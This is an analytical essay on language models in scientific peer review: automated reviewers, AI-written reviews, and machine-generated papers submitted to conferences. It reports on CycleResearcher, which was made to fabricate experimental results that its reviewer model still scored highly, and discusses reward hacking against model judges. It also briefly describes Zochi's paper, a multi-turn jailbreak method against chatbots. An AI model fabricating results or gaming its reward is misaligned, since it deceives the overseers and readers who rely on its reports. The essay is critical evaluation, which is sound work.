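### Planted errors and the SPECS benchmark

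The AAAI team also tested the system on planted errors, using a benchmark called SPECS, after the five passes. They had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference, introducing one error at a time. This produced 783 altered papers. Another model then judged whether each review identified the planted error. The team compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

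| Type of error | Altered papers | Single prompt | Matching pass alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The final reviews caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the single prompt. The largest gain was on story errors, such as a claim that the evidence no longer supports. On significance errors, the final reviews did worse than the significance pass alone, with a net loss of 13 errors out of 154, because GPT-5 found some of these errors but left them out when it combined its findings. The trouble with importance that survey respondents complained about therefore came partly from how the system chose what to include.

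Two people examined 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were real scientific errors that a reviewer should point out. They considered nine too minor and disagreed about the other four. The 22 included only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. A review can therefore score points on the benchmark through the kind of nitpicking that respondents disliked. The 15-point gain on correctness errors is more convincing because six of the seven sampled were valid.

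The team did not report results for the unaltered papers, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. The full system also used far more computation than the single prompt, and its web search could have found the original version of an altered paper. The comparison supports using the system over the single prompt, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the five-part design.

### Comments on reviewers' drafts

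ICLR had tried a more modest use of models for its 2025 conference. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read selected reviews about an hour after they were submitted and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

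*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback and used the rest as a control group. Nearly 19,000 of the selected reviews received comments, and reviewers revised 26.6% of those. Reviewers also revised 9.4% of the reviews in the control group, so the comments probably raised the revision rate by about 17 percentage points.

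The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues had chosen cases in which the reviewer followed most of the suggestions. The comments had no clear effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

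In one exchange, such a comment changed a reviewer's objection without removing it. The reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When told in the system's comment that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3. Anyone forecasting the reviewer's final objections would also have had to predict the effect of that comment.

### Feedback for authors before submission

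An objection is most useful to authors before referees see the paper. Before the ICML deadline in January 2026, Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 manuscripts, usually within half an hour. Only the authors saw its comments. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that authors rated the comments "very" or "mostly" helpful in 73.3% of the 869 survey responses. Among authors with experimental results, 31% said the tool had prompted them to run new experiments. One author praised it for letting authors deal with issues that "could potentially be questioned by reviewers".

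Authors can legitimately act on a forecast here. An author who runs a missing experiment may learn that the original claim was wrong, and referees get a better paper to judge. But an author can also fix only what referees would notice, as in the earlier example of the shrunken network. The survey can't distinguish between these responses, and it doesn't show whether papers did better in review when their authors used the tool. ICML offered the tool to nearly everyone, so comparing users with non-users would mostly reflect differences in who chose to use it. Offering it to a random half of the authors who asked for it would have been a much better test.

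NeurIPS also offered authors the tool in 2026. Reviewers cannot see its comments, and the tool is not part of the conference's own experiment with AI-assisted reviewing.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

In that experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper: no model, free use of a model with minimal guidance, or use of a model with more structured guidance. Both the reviewers and the papers' authors must agree to take part. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. Joydeep Biswas, the first author of the report on the AAAI trial, leads the study.

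NeurIPS had published no results by early December 2026. Reviewers use a model built into OpenReview, and the researchers log everything the reviewers and the model write. These logs may provide the most useful evidence, because the researchers could use them to check whether the reviewer or the model raised an objection first. The area chairs' ratings will need to be interpreted more cautiously. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which people rated reviews more highly after researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information.

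### Reviews written by models without disclosure

The AAAI survey treats its other reviews as human, but some reviewers probably used models too. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) criticises the AAAI team for not examining this. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimates that models fully wrote 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026. More than half of all the reviews for that conference showed some sign of model use.

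Pangram sells the detector behind these figures, so it has an interest in finding a large problem. But the detector did well on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It classified none of them as fully generated and, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, flagged only 12 of more than 10,000 as edited by a model to any degree. NeurIPS also cites internal and external audits that put the false positive rate below 0.1%.

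Those tests show that the detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for a model's, but not how well it separates model-written reviews from human reviews that a model polished. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors in which polished human reviews were often classified as model-written. Some of the 21% may therefore contain the reviewer's own judgement in a model's words.

Fully generated reviews gave an average score of about 4.4, and fully human ones about 4.1. Emi argues that the scores should have been the same if models had only polished the text, so many reviewers must have let models judge the papers as well. The gap is consistent with the leniency of many models, but reviewers who rely on a model may also be less expert or more rushed, and might have given different scores even without one.

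ICLR's rules for 2026 allowed reviewers to use models as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its response to the findings, ICLR said it would use detectors only to pick out reviews for area chairs to inspect more closely. Reviewers could have their own submissions rejected over false claims or invented references. ICLR also asked authors to report such reviews, but as Plagiarism Today points out, authors have little reason to complain about a review that favours their paper.

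ICML went further and banned some reviewers from using models at all, though only if they had said they would accept such a policy. It then hid text in the PDFs that could leave a recognisable trace in a review if someone gave the file to a model. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this caught 506 reviewers, who had used models in 795 reviews. Some of them were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected 497 papers because of their violations. The penalty was for breaking an agreement, and Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they did not judge the quality of the reviews.

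The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the ban. The true rate of rule-breaking was almost certainly much higher, since the method mainly caught people who gave the model the whole file and copied its answer. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% admitted breaking the ban, not counting the reviewers ICML had caught. Pangram's detector classed only 52.2% of a sample of reviews for papers under the ban as human-written. The rest may include some false alarms, but probably not enough to bring the figure near 1.5%.

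The other group of ICML reviewers had looser rules. They could use models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. In the survey, 36.5% of them reported doing something the policy prohibited. About a quarter had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what the policy allowed.

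Scores were similar under ICML's two policies even though reviewers used models less under the ban. ICML had randomly assigned the ban to a tenth of the papers whose authors accepted either policy. Pangram classed about 59% of those papers' reviews as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the looser policy, but the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. If a model's involvement raised a review's score by half a point, the difference in use should have raised the average by about 0.11, which the experiment was large enough to detect. But much of that involvement was probably polishing, so fully generated reviews could still give higher scores.

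### How this affects comparisons with human reviewers

If a supposedly human report was written by another model, researchers may count a model's agreement with it as successful forecasting. Suppose a model's review shares 30% of its points with a real referee's, two real referees also share 30%, and two model-written reviews share 60%. The model is then as good as a second referee at anticipating a person's objections, but it would score higher if some of the "human" reports were model-written.

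If models wrote 21% of the supposedly human reports, the model's measured overlap would rise to 36%, because about one comparison in five would be between two models. The baseline for pairs of referees would rise only to 31%, because models would write both reports in only 4% of pairs. The model would then appear to beat a second referee by five points without predicting people any better. These overlap figures are invented, but models' reviews do resemble each other more than human reviews do. Fichtl and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with referees used reviews from ICLR 2026, the year of the 21% estimate.

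Removing the reviews that a detector flags would only partly help, because detectors work from wording and can't catch an objection that a reviewer got from a model and put in their own words. Reviews from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but they may be in the training data of today's models, along with the decisions.

Conferences could collect better data. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, is comparing several AI reviewing systems. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, the conference shows the AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviews. The official AI reviews therefore can't influence the referees' first reports. The unassisted condition at NeurIPS should also produce reviews written without a model, provided participants don't use one anyway.

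## The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

A system that writes research papers on its own can produce more than people will read, so its developers use another model to judge them. The best-known such system is the AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with several universities. Its Automated Reviewer matches ICLR's decisions about as well as one human committee matches another's, but it accepts far too many papers. The developers also use the reviewer's scores to argue that machine-written papers are improving, but the test against ICLR decisions gives that argument only limited support.

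### From idea to review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models first propose research ideas and search the literature, discarding any idea too similar to published work. They then write code and run experiments. The more open-ended version of the system tries many variants of an experiment, debugs or drops the ones that fail, and builds on the most promising. Finally, the models write up the results as a conference paper, and the Automated Reviewer assesses it. The open-ended version takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce one paper.

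The reviewer runs on o4-mini, a fairly cheap OpenAI model from 2025, and works as follows:

1. o4-mini receives the paper with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and an instruction to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious conference.
2. It writes a review with strengths, weaknesses and questions. It scores soundness, presentation, contribution and its own confidence, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and makes a preliminary decision.
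3. It does this five times, independently.
4. A model acting as area chair reads the five reviews, looks for a consensus and makes the final decision.

The reviewer relies on prompts alone, whereas Konan and colleagues trained PaperScorer on past decisions. It also works from the PDF, so it can detect a mistake in the code only if the paper contains evidence of it. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the AI Scientist's common failures.

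### The test against ICLR decisions

Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on two sets of papers. The first had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose outcomes o4-mini might have seen in training. The second had papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training data ended. For a human benchmark, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and the other's as predictions.

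| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 73% | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 65% | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 63% | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |
| Always "reject", ICLR 2025 | 50% | 56% | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |

The human committee correctly classified 48% of the accepted papers and 83% of the rejected ones. On 2025 papers, the automated reviewer's rates were the reverse, at 83% for accepted papers and 48% for rejected ones. Their balanced accuracies are identical because both pairs of rates average 65.5%.

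The human error rates leave out withdrawn papers. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews. Among the other 764, the second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted (52%) and accepted 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected (17%). The benchmark therefore describes whole committees, each with several reviewers and an area chair, and does not directly measure how reliable a single referee is.

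The reviewer is much more lenient than ICLR. Always predicting "reject" was right for 56% of the 2025 papers in the test, so ICLR accepted about 44% of them. Out of 1,000 such papers, the reviewer would accept about 656, made up of 365 of the 440 that ICLR accepted and 291 of the 560 that it rejected.

An older version of the reviewer, which used GPT-4o, was more balanced. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested it on 500 ICLR papers from 2022. The reviewer accepted 31% of the papers ICLR had rejected and rejected 39% of those ICLR had accepted, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. The newer reviewer seems to accept papers more readily without being much better at telling the two groups apart, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

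Memorised decisions probably don't explain much of the result. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% to 66% on the papers o4-mini couldn't have seen, which is within the statistical uncertainty.

### Why F1 favours the lenient judge

F1 is the one measure on which the reviewer clearly beats the human committee. It combines precision, here the share of the judge's acceptances that the conference also accepted, with recall, the share of the conference's accepted papers that the judge also accepted:

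F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second NeurIPS committee accepted 195 papers, 99 of which the first committee also accepted. Measured against the first committee's decisions, its precision was 99/195 (51%), its recall was 99/206 (48%), and its F1 was 0.49. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer's precision was 365/656 (56%), its recall was 83%, and its F1 was 0.67.

This formula doesn't include correct rejections. A judge who accepts freely gains recall and loses only precision, and the loss is small when the conference accepts many of the papers. ICLR accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 test, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. The next table recalculates F1 with the same conference acceptance rate for every judge, assuming that each judge's error rates stay the same.

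| Share of papers accepted | Human committee | Automated Reviewer | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, as in the NeurIPS experiment | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 44%, as in the ICLR 2025 test | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The reviewer's lead of 0.18 shrinks to 0.10 with the ICLR mix and to 0.02 with the NeurIPS mix. With the ICLR mix, a program that accepted every paper would also beat the human committee. Lu and colleagues report that the reviewer's advantage in F1 was statistically significant but the difference in accuracy was not. The significant result is therefore on F1, which favors lenient reviewers, and it comes from comparing groups with different shares of accepted papers.

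False acceptances and false rejections also have different consequences when the reviewer is used to filter papers. Suppose an automated system writes 1,000 papers, of which a conference would accept 100. At its 2025 error rates, the reviewer would accept 83 of those 100 and 468 of the other 900, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good enough. A committee with the NeurIPS error rates would accept 48 good papers and 153 others, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good enough. It would also reject the other 52 good papers, which matters less if the system can easily produce more.

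### Two conferences, two sets of papers

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because NeurIPS and ICLR receive different papers. They had little choice, since ICLR has no large experiment with two committees and NeurIPS keeps most of its rejections private.

The NeurIPS experiment may also understate how consistent human reviewers are, which would make the human benchmark a little easier to match. Authors knew that two committees were reviewing their paper, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 papers whose authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. Replying to only one committee would make the two more likely to disagree.

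If the accepted papers in this test carried their authors' names, as in the AI Scientist dataset that Konan and colleagues examined, some of the reviewer's 66% could also come from recognising well-known authors or a finished layout.

The result still has some value, since the reviewer's balanced accuracy of 66% is close to PaperScorer's 68% and the reviewer had no training on decisions. Sakana AI makes a stronger claim in its announcement, calling the reviewer "as reliable as human reviewers" at giving scores, but the published table reports results for decisions, not scores. Even the AUC figures in the table are nearly identical to the balanced accuracies, as they would be if they were calculated from the yes-or-no decisions alone.

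### Are machine-written papers getting better?

Lu and colleagues use the scores to compare versions of the AI Scientist. They ran it with about a dozen base models, from GPT-4 to models from mid-2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had the Automated Reviewer score three to six papers for each. Newer models got higher scores, and release date accounted for about half of the variation. Sakana AI describes this improvement as "a clear scaling law". Scores also rose as the researchers increased the number of experiments the system could try from 5 to 30, though the chart covers only the range from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 10.

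The automated reviewer and the AI Scientist are both built on language models, and they may share some of the same ones. In its standard form, the open-ended AI Scientist uses OpenAI's o3 for ideas, GPT-4o for feedback on figures, a model such as OpenAI's o1 to write the manuscript, and Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code. An OpenAI-based reviewer's possible bias toward OpenAI's writing is unlikely to have produced the whole trend, because the base models in the comparison came from three companies.

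Better presentation is a more serious alternative explanation. Newer models write more fluently and make tidier figures, and a reviewer influenced by those things would give higher scores even if the science were no better. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting a paper can raise its scores from AI reviewers without improving the research. When Teo and colleagues planted contradictions in papers, a version of the AI Scientist's reviewer caught only 7% of them. Higher scores from a reviewer that misses so many contradictions are weak evidence of sounder research.

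This explanation works less well for the experiment budget, because the same models wrote the papers whether they had 5 attempts or 30. But more attempts produce more results and figures, and both common sense and Konan and colleagues' simple features suggest that reviewers like those.

The ICLR test used human-written papers, many of them near the acceptance threshold. The AI Scientist's papers score well below that threshold and have faults that are rarer in human work, such as inaccurate citations or the same figure printed twice. Nobody has shown that an expert would notice any difference between a paper this reviewer scores 3.4 and one it scores 3.9.

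Newer models probably do produce better papers, given how much better they have become at programming, but the estimated size of the improvement depends on the automated reviewer's scores. Researchers could check it by giving experts a mix of unlabelled papers written with old and new base models. So far, only three of the AI Scientist's papers in this study have gone to outside referees, which is far too few for such a check.

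### Training a writer to please a reviewer

The Automated Reviewer scores papers after the AI Scientist has finished them, so the AI Scientist has not been trained on those scores. Other systems use a reviewer's scores for training. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write papers and another, CycleReviewer, to judge them.

CycleReviewer was trained on the reviews of about 4,200 ICLR papers. It simulates several referees, from the harshest to the kindest, and averages their scores. On held-out papers, its scores differed from the human referees' average by a mean of 0.92 points, while a single referee's score differed from the average of the others by 1.16. That is a reduction of about a fifth, although the abstract gives 26.89%. Part of the advantage arises because a single referee's score includes personal quirks, which a cautious prediction near the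 middle of the scale avoids. CycleReviewer predicted 74% of the decisions correctly, about the same as an individual referee.

Weng and colleagues first trained CycleResearcher, the model that writes papers, on more than 12,000 published papers. They then gave it the reference lists of recent papers and had it write three new papers from each list, which CycleReviewer scored. Further training made CycleResearcher more likely to produce text like the highest-scoring paper and less likely to produce text like the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then repeated the process with the improved model.

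The researchers openly state that they had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results to save time. CycleReviewer still gave its papers an average score of 5.36, slightly higher than the 5.24 it gave to real preprints by human researchers. A referee who sees only the manuscript might also be fooled, since plausible invented numbers look the same as measured ones. But a model trained with such scores as its reward learns to make up convincing results as readily as it learns to plan good experiments.

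Training against the reviewer raised the average score from 5.12 by only about a quarter of a point. Selection raised scores much more. When CycleResearcher wrote 100 papers and CycleReviewer picked the best, the papers it picked averaged 7.02, far above the average for accepted conference papers. Three experts in natural language processing then read papers chosen this way and papers by the AI Scientist.

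| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

The human score for accepted papers comes from ICLR's own referees, and the first row compares different sets of papers, so small differences mean little. The disagreement in the last row is hard to dismiss, because CycleReviewer rated the selected papers more than a point above accepted human-written papers, while people rated them about a point and a half below.

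Strictness among the experts may explain part of the gap. They scored the AI Scientist's papers 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did, and those papers had not been selected for high CycleReviewer scores. For the selected papers, the gap was 2.2 points. The extra 1.5 points is nearly as large as the 1.7 points that picking the best of 100 had added, so on these small samples, most of the improvement from selection could have been an illusion.

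Any reviewer scores some papers too high and others too low. Picking the highest-scoring paper out of 100 therefore selects partly for quality and partly for upward errors, even if the writer has no tendency to exploit the reviewer. A larger pool is more likely to include a paper with a large upward error. Training on the scores adds another danger, which Weng and colleagues call reward hacking, in which the writer learns whatever earns a high score, including superficial habits unrelated to good research. They propose updating the reviewer along with the writer. That would help only if the updates included new human judgements of the writer's papers, because otherwise the two models could drift away from human standards together.

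### When the judge and the author make the same mistakes

If the author and the reviewer are similar language models, the reviewer would tend to miss the errors the author is most likely to make, because it would probably have the same gaps in its knowledge. In the invented example of the shrunken network, the researchers tuned their method on the test images. A language model that didn't recognise this as a mistake might do it in its own experiments, and a reviewer built on a similar model would then approve the paper.

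There is some evidence that models overlap in this way. Baumann and colleagues reported that AI reviewers' scores agree with each other much more than with people's. They also found that on the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and fully AI-generated reviews, average human scores predicted the decisions better (an AUC of 0.82) than average AI scores (0.71). Most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews reduces noise, so the real difference in quality may be smaller.

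The AI Scientist runs the same reviewer five times, which removes chance mistakes from a single run but not a blind spot that all five runs share. Repetition can still find more errors in a paper, as it did for Teo and colleagues' system. The Automated Reviewer may lose this benefit in its last step, because an area chair looking for consensus may drop a serious problem that only one review mentioned.

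Sharing a base model with the reviewer does not automatically lead to higher scores. The largest version of CycleResearcher was built on Mistral-Large-2, as was CycleReviewer, yet it scored lower (5.15) than the version built on a Qwen model from another company (5.38). The versions also differed in size and training, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the problem is more about flaws that models miss than about a preference for output from related models.

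Newer projects try to reward reviewers for finding real problems. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains small Qwen models to assess whether a paper is sound, and compares this reward with two more familiar ones, for sharing wording with a human review and for producing a review that a judge prefers to the human one. The aim is sensible, because in Teo and colleagues' study, resemblance to human reviews was a poor guide to whether a review detected errors. But the reward model learned to judge soundness from GPT-5.4, which also grades the automated tests, so a flaw that GPT-5.4 can't recognise could go unrewarded in training and unnoticed in testing. The project's human evaluations are a more independent check. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models both to review papers and to write rebuttals. It emphasises evidence for each criticism, since listing more weaknesses does not make a review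 better.

An outside check is a more reliable remedy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the example of FunSearch, in which a language model proposed mathematical programs and a computer ran them to see how well they worked, so the model's own opinion of them didn't matter. Most research has no such test. Of the 24 working research systems the survey examined, nine closed the loop from result to next experiment without a person. Seven of those only reran experiments mechanically, one claimed a check that nobody outside had confirmed, and one, which predated language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside the loop.

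### Do model-assisted reviews favour model-assisted papers?

If models preferred text by other models, a model reviewer would be a biased judge of machine-written papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as model-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At first the answer seemed to be yes. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

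| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written with and without model assistance, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this difference, to 0.376, and it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

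The comparison still involved different papers, though, and the model-assisted papers were weaker on average. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the ratings within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra kindness fell to 0.096 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

They then sorted the papers by quality, using one human review that they left out of the comparison. Model-assisted reviews gave weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, regardless of who had written the papers, and gave good papers about the same scores. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. Much of the apparent favouritism towards them was therefore general leniency towards weak papers, which were more often model-assisted.

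The extra leniency ranged from −0.09 to 0.37 points across the four quality groups and was not statistically significant in any of them. The average, weighted by each group's number of model-assisted papers, is about 0.05 points. The study had only 333 such papers, 29 of them in the strongest group, so it could have missed a modest preference. A separate analysis in the same study compared ratings across papers and found a significant effect of around half a point for papers of middling quality. The within-paper comparison found no similar effect for those papers, and it is more trustworthy because it holds the paper constant.

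Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews, using a prompt based on the AI Scientist's. It gave nearly every ICLR paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. Its scores were higher than human referees' by 2.2 points for model-assisted papers and 1.6 for human ones. The narrow range of scores could produce this gap without favouritism, because a reviewer that gives every paper a 6.5 adds 2.5 points to a paper that people rated 4 and only 1.5 to one they rated 5. The gap disappeared among accepted papers, where quality was more even.

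GPT-4o was too strict as area chair. Given the human reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. If o4-mini behaves similarly, the Automated Reviewer's leniency comes from its five reviews and not from the final step that combines them. Asking a model to reconsider its own lenient reviews would then do little to make the decision stricter.

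These results concern papers by people who had some help from a model. They don't show how a model judges a paper whose idea, experiments and text all came from another model. The Automated Reviewer's scores show no sign of a strong preference for such papers, since it rated most of the AI Scientist's work well below the level of an accepted paper.

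## Machine-written papers sent to human reviewers

In 2025 several groups sent papers written by AI systems to human reviewers. One of the AI Scientist's papers passed peer review at an ICLR workshop, and the startup Intology got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing. These acceptances show that machine-written papers can meet the standards of some venues, but not that the systems anticipated their reviewers' objections. Sound research, a familiar style, a well-chosen venue or human selection could also explain the acceptances.

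### The ICLR workshop experiment

Workshops run alongside a main conference and accept work at an earlier stage. Lu and colleagues, who developed the AI Scientist, chose "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning that welcomes negative results. They had approval from the ethics board of the University of British Columbia and the consent of both ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

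In *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), people decided what to submit. The system proposed about twenty ideas based on the workshop's theme, then about twenty more when the researchers asked for practical applications. The researchers picked three of these, ran the whole pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They looked for papers that fitted the workshop's topic, had correct formatting, and came with code that ran and did what the idea required. They didn't edit the code, results or text, but for a paper on recognising crop pests they downloaded a dataset the system couldn't fetch itself and cut it to a tenth of its size.

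The most successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the acceptance threshold. The paper on crop pests scored 3, 7 and 4, and the paper on how mislabelled training data affects a model's confidence got a 3 in both of its published reviews.

The researchers had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed, because the field hadn't decided whether machine-written papers belong in the scientific record. The organisers therefore never made a formal decision on the best paper. In Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), "passing" means an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The company concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers said they would very probably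 have accepted it.

### The errors in the papers

The successful paper was about whether neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. The AI Scientist added a training penalty for abrupt changes in how the network represents successive steps of its input. The penalty didn't improve results on artificial arithmetic problems and sometimes made them worse. Yamada and colleagues judged the paper technically sound and borderline for the workshop. They thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

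When they examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. This weakens the paper's main finding, because testing a network on examples it was trained on is a poor way to find out whether a method helps with new ones. They also found a misread graph and a figure that contradicted the text. The AI Scientist had cited a 2016 textbook for the type of network it used, instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

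Neither of the two published reviews mentions any of these problems. The researchers also warned that the unclear description could lead readers to think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states rather than its input embeddings. One reviewer made this mistake and gave the paper a 7. The other gave it a 6 and reported low confidence in the assessment. The reviewers did reasonably ask for other kinds of network, less artificial tasks, and a clearer reason why the penalty should work.

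The other two papers had more visible faults. The one on mislabelled data had question marks in place of citations, duplicated figures, and conclusions about temperature scaling, a correction method that the AI Scientist had programmed but never used. One reviewer called the paper unfinished. In the paper on crop pests, the AI Scientist wrote that it had studied "multi-dataset training", but it had trained a separate model on each dataset. A reviewer who gave the paper a 3 couldn't work out what the term meant, while the reviewer who gave it a 7 repeated the claim as a finding.

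These were the best manuscripts from several runs, so the typical one was presumably worse. The system wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what a similar system could do today.

### What one acceptance in three shows

The workshop accepted 70% of its papers. If three average papers each had an independent 70% chance, the probability that at least one would get in is

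1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, or 97%

and the probability that one or none would get in is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, or 22%

On average, two of three average papers would get in. The AI Scientist did slightly worse, with one of its three accepted, but three average papers would do no better about one time in five. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop.

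If each paper had only a 20% chance of acceptance, a system that submitted three would still get at least one accepted 49% of the time. One acceptance in three is compatible with almost any underlying acceptance rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%).

The three papers weren't a random sample of the system's output, either. Selection can make a success likely even when most manuscripts are poor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that only 10% of the system's manuscripts were good enough, that the researchers ran each of the three ideas five times, and that they could always recognise a good manuscript. The chance of submitting at least one good paper would then be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

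Yamada and colleagues are open about the filtering. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and they compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Lu and colleagues add that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater total cost. That is true, but somebody would then have to find the good ones, and the AI Scientist's own reviewer is too lenient to do this well. Still, the experiment shows that by early 2025 an AI system could write a paper, with no human editing, that workshop reviewers thought worth accepting.

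### Carl

The startup Autoscience Institute had a higher success rate at ICLR 2025 with its system, Carl. Workshops accepted three of Carl's four papers, and according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), the reviewers didn't know that Carl was a machine. AI News (2025) reports that the acceptances were in the Tiny Papers track.

In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI describes another group's submissions to that track, almost certainly Carl's. It says that people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and corrected the citations, and that the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers even though the reviewers on average recommended rejection. Sakana AI is a competitor, but it says it took these details from the other group's own technical report.

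In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, Buntz (2025) reports Autoscience's criticisms of Sakana AI's experiment. The company argues that Carl had a higher acceptance rate, that its papers also passed a meta-review, and that they didn't go to a niche workshop for negative results. The higher acceptance rate isn't much of an advantage, because at a venue that takes 70% of submissions, four average papers would get three or more acceptances 65% of the time.

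An improved version of Carl later had a full-length paper accepted at an ICLR workshop. This time, Autoscience says, people made only minor edits to citations and formatting. The paper reports that a simple classifier could use a language model's internal representations of the first few tokens to predict, with 93.1% accuracy, whether the model would refuse a request.

### Zochi

Intology announced that the main conference of ACL 2025, the leading venue for research on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. The paper's meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, so this acceptance is considerably better evidence of competent research than acceptance by a workshop. However, Intology submitted only this paper, because it considered the work valuable enough, and one hand-picked success doesn't show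 how often Zochi's papers would be accepted.

The paper, *Tempest*, presents a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. The method explores several lines of conversation in parallel and builds on any reply that partly complies. Intology reports that it succeeded against GPT-4 97% of the time.

Intology calls this the first time an AI system has "independently" passed peer review at a conference of this rank. People gave Zochi only a general topic, "novel jailbreaking methods", and Zochi developed the method, ran the experiments and wrote most of the text. But people made the figures, checked the results and code, and fixed small errors. They also wrote the rebuttal, so the case provides no evidence that Zochi could answer reviewers' objections.

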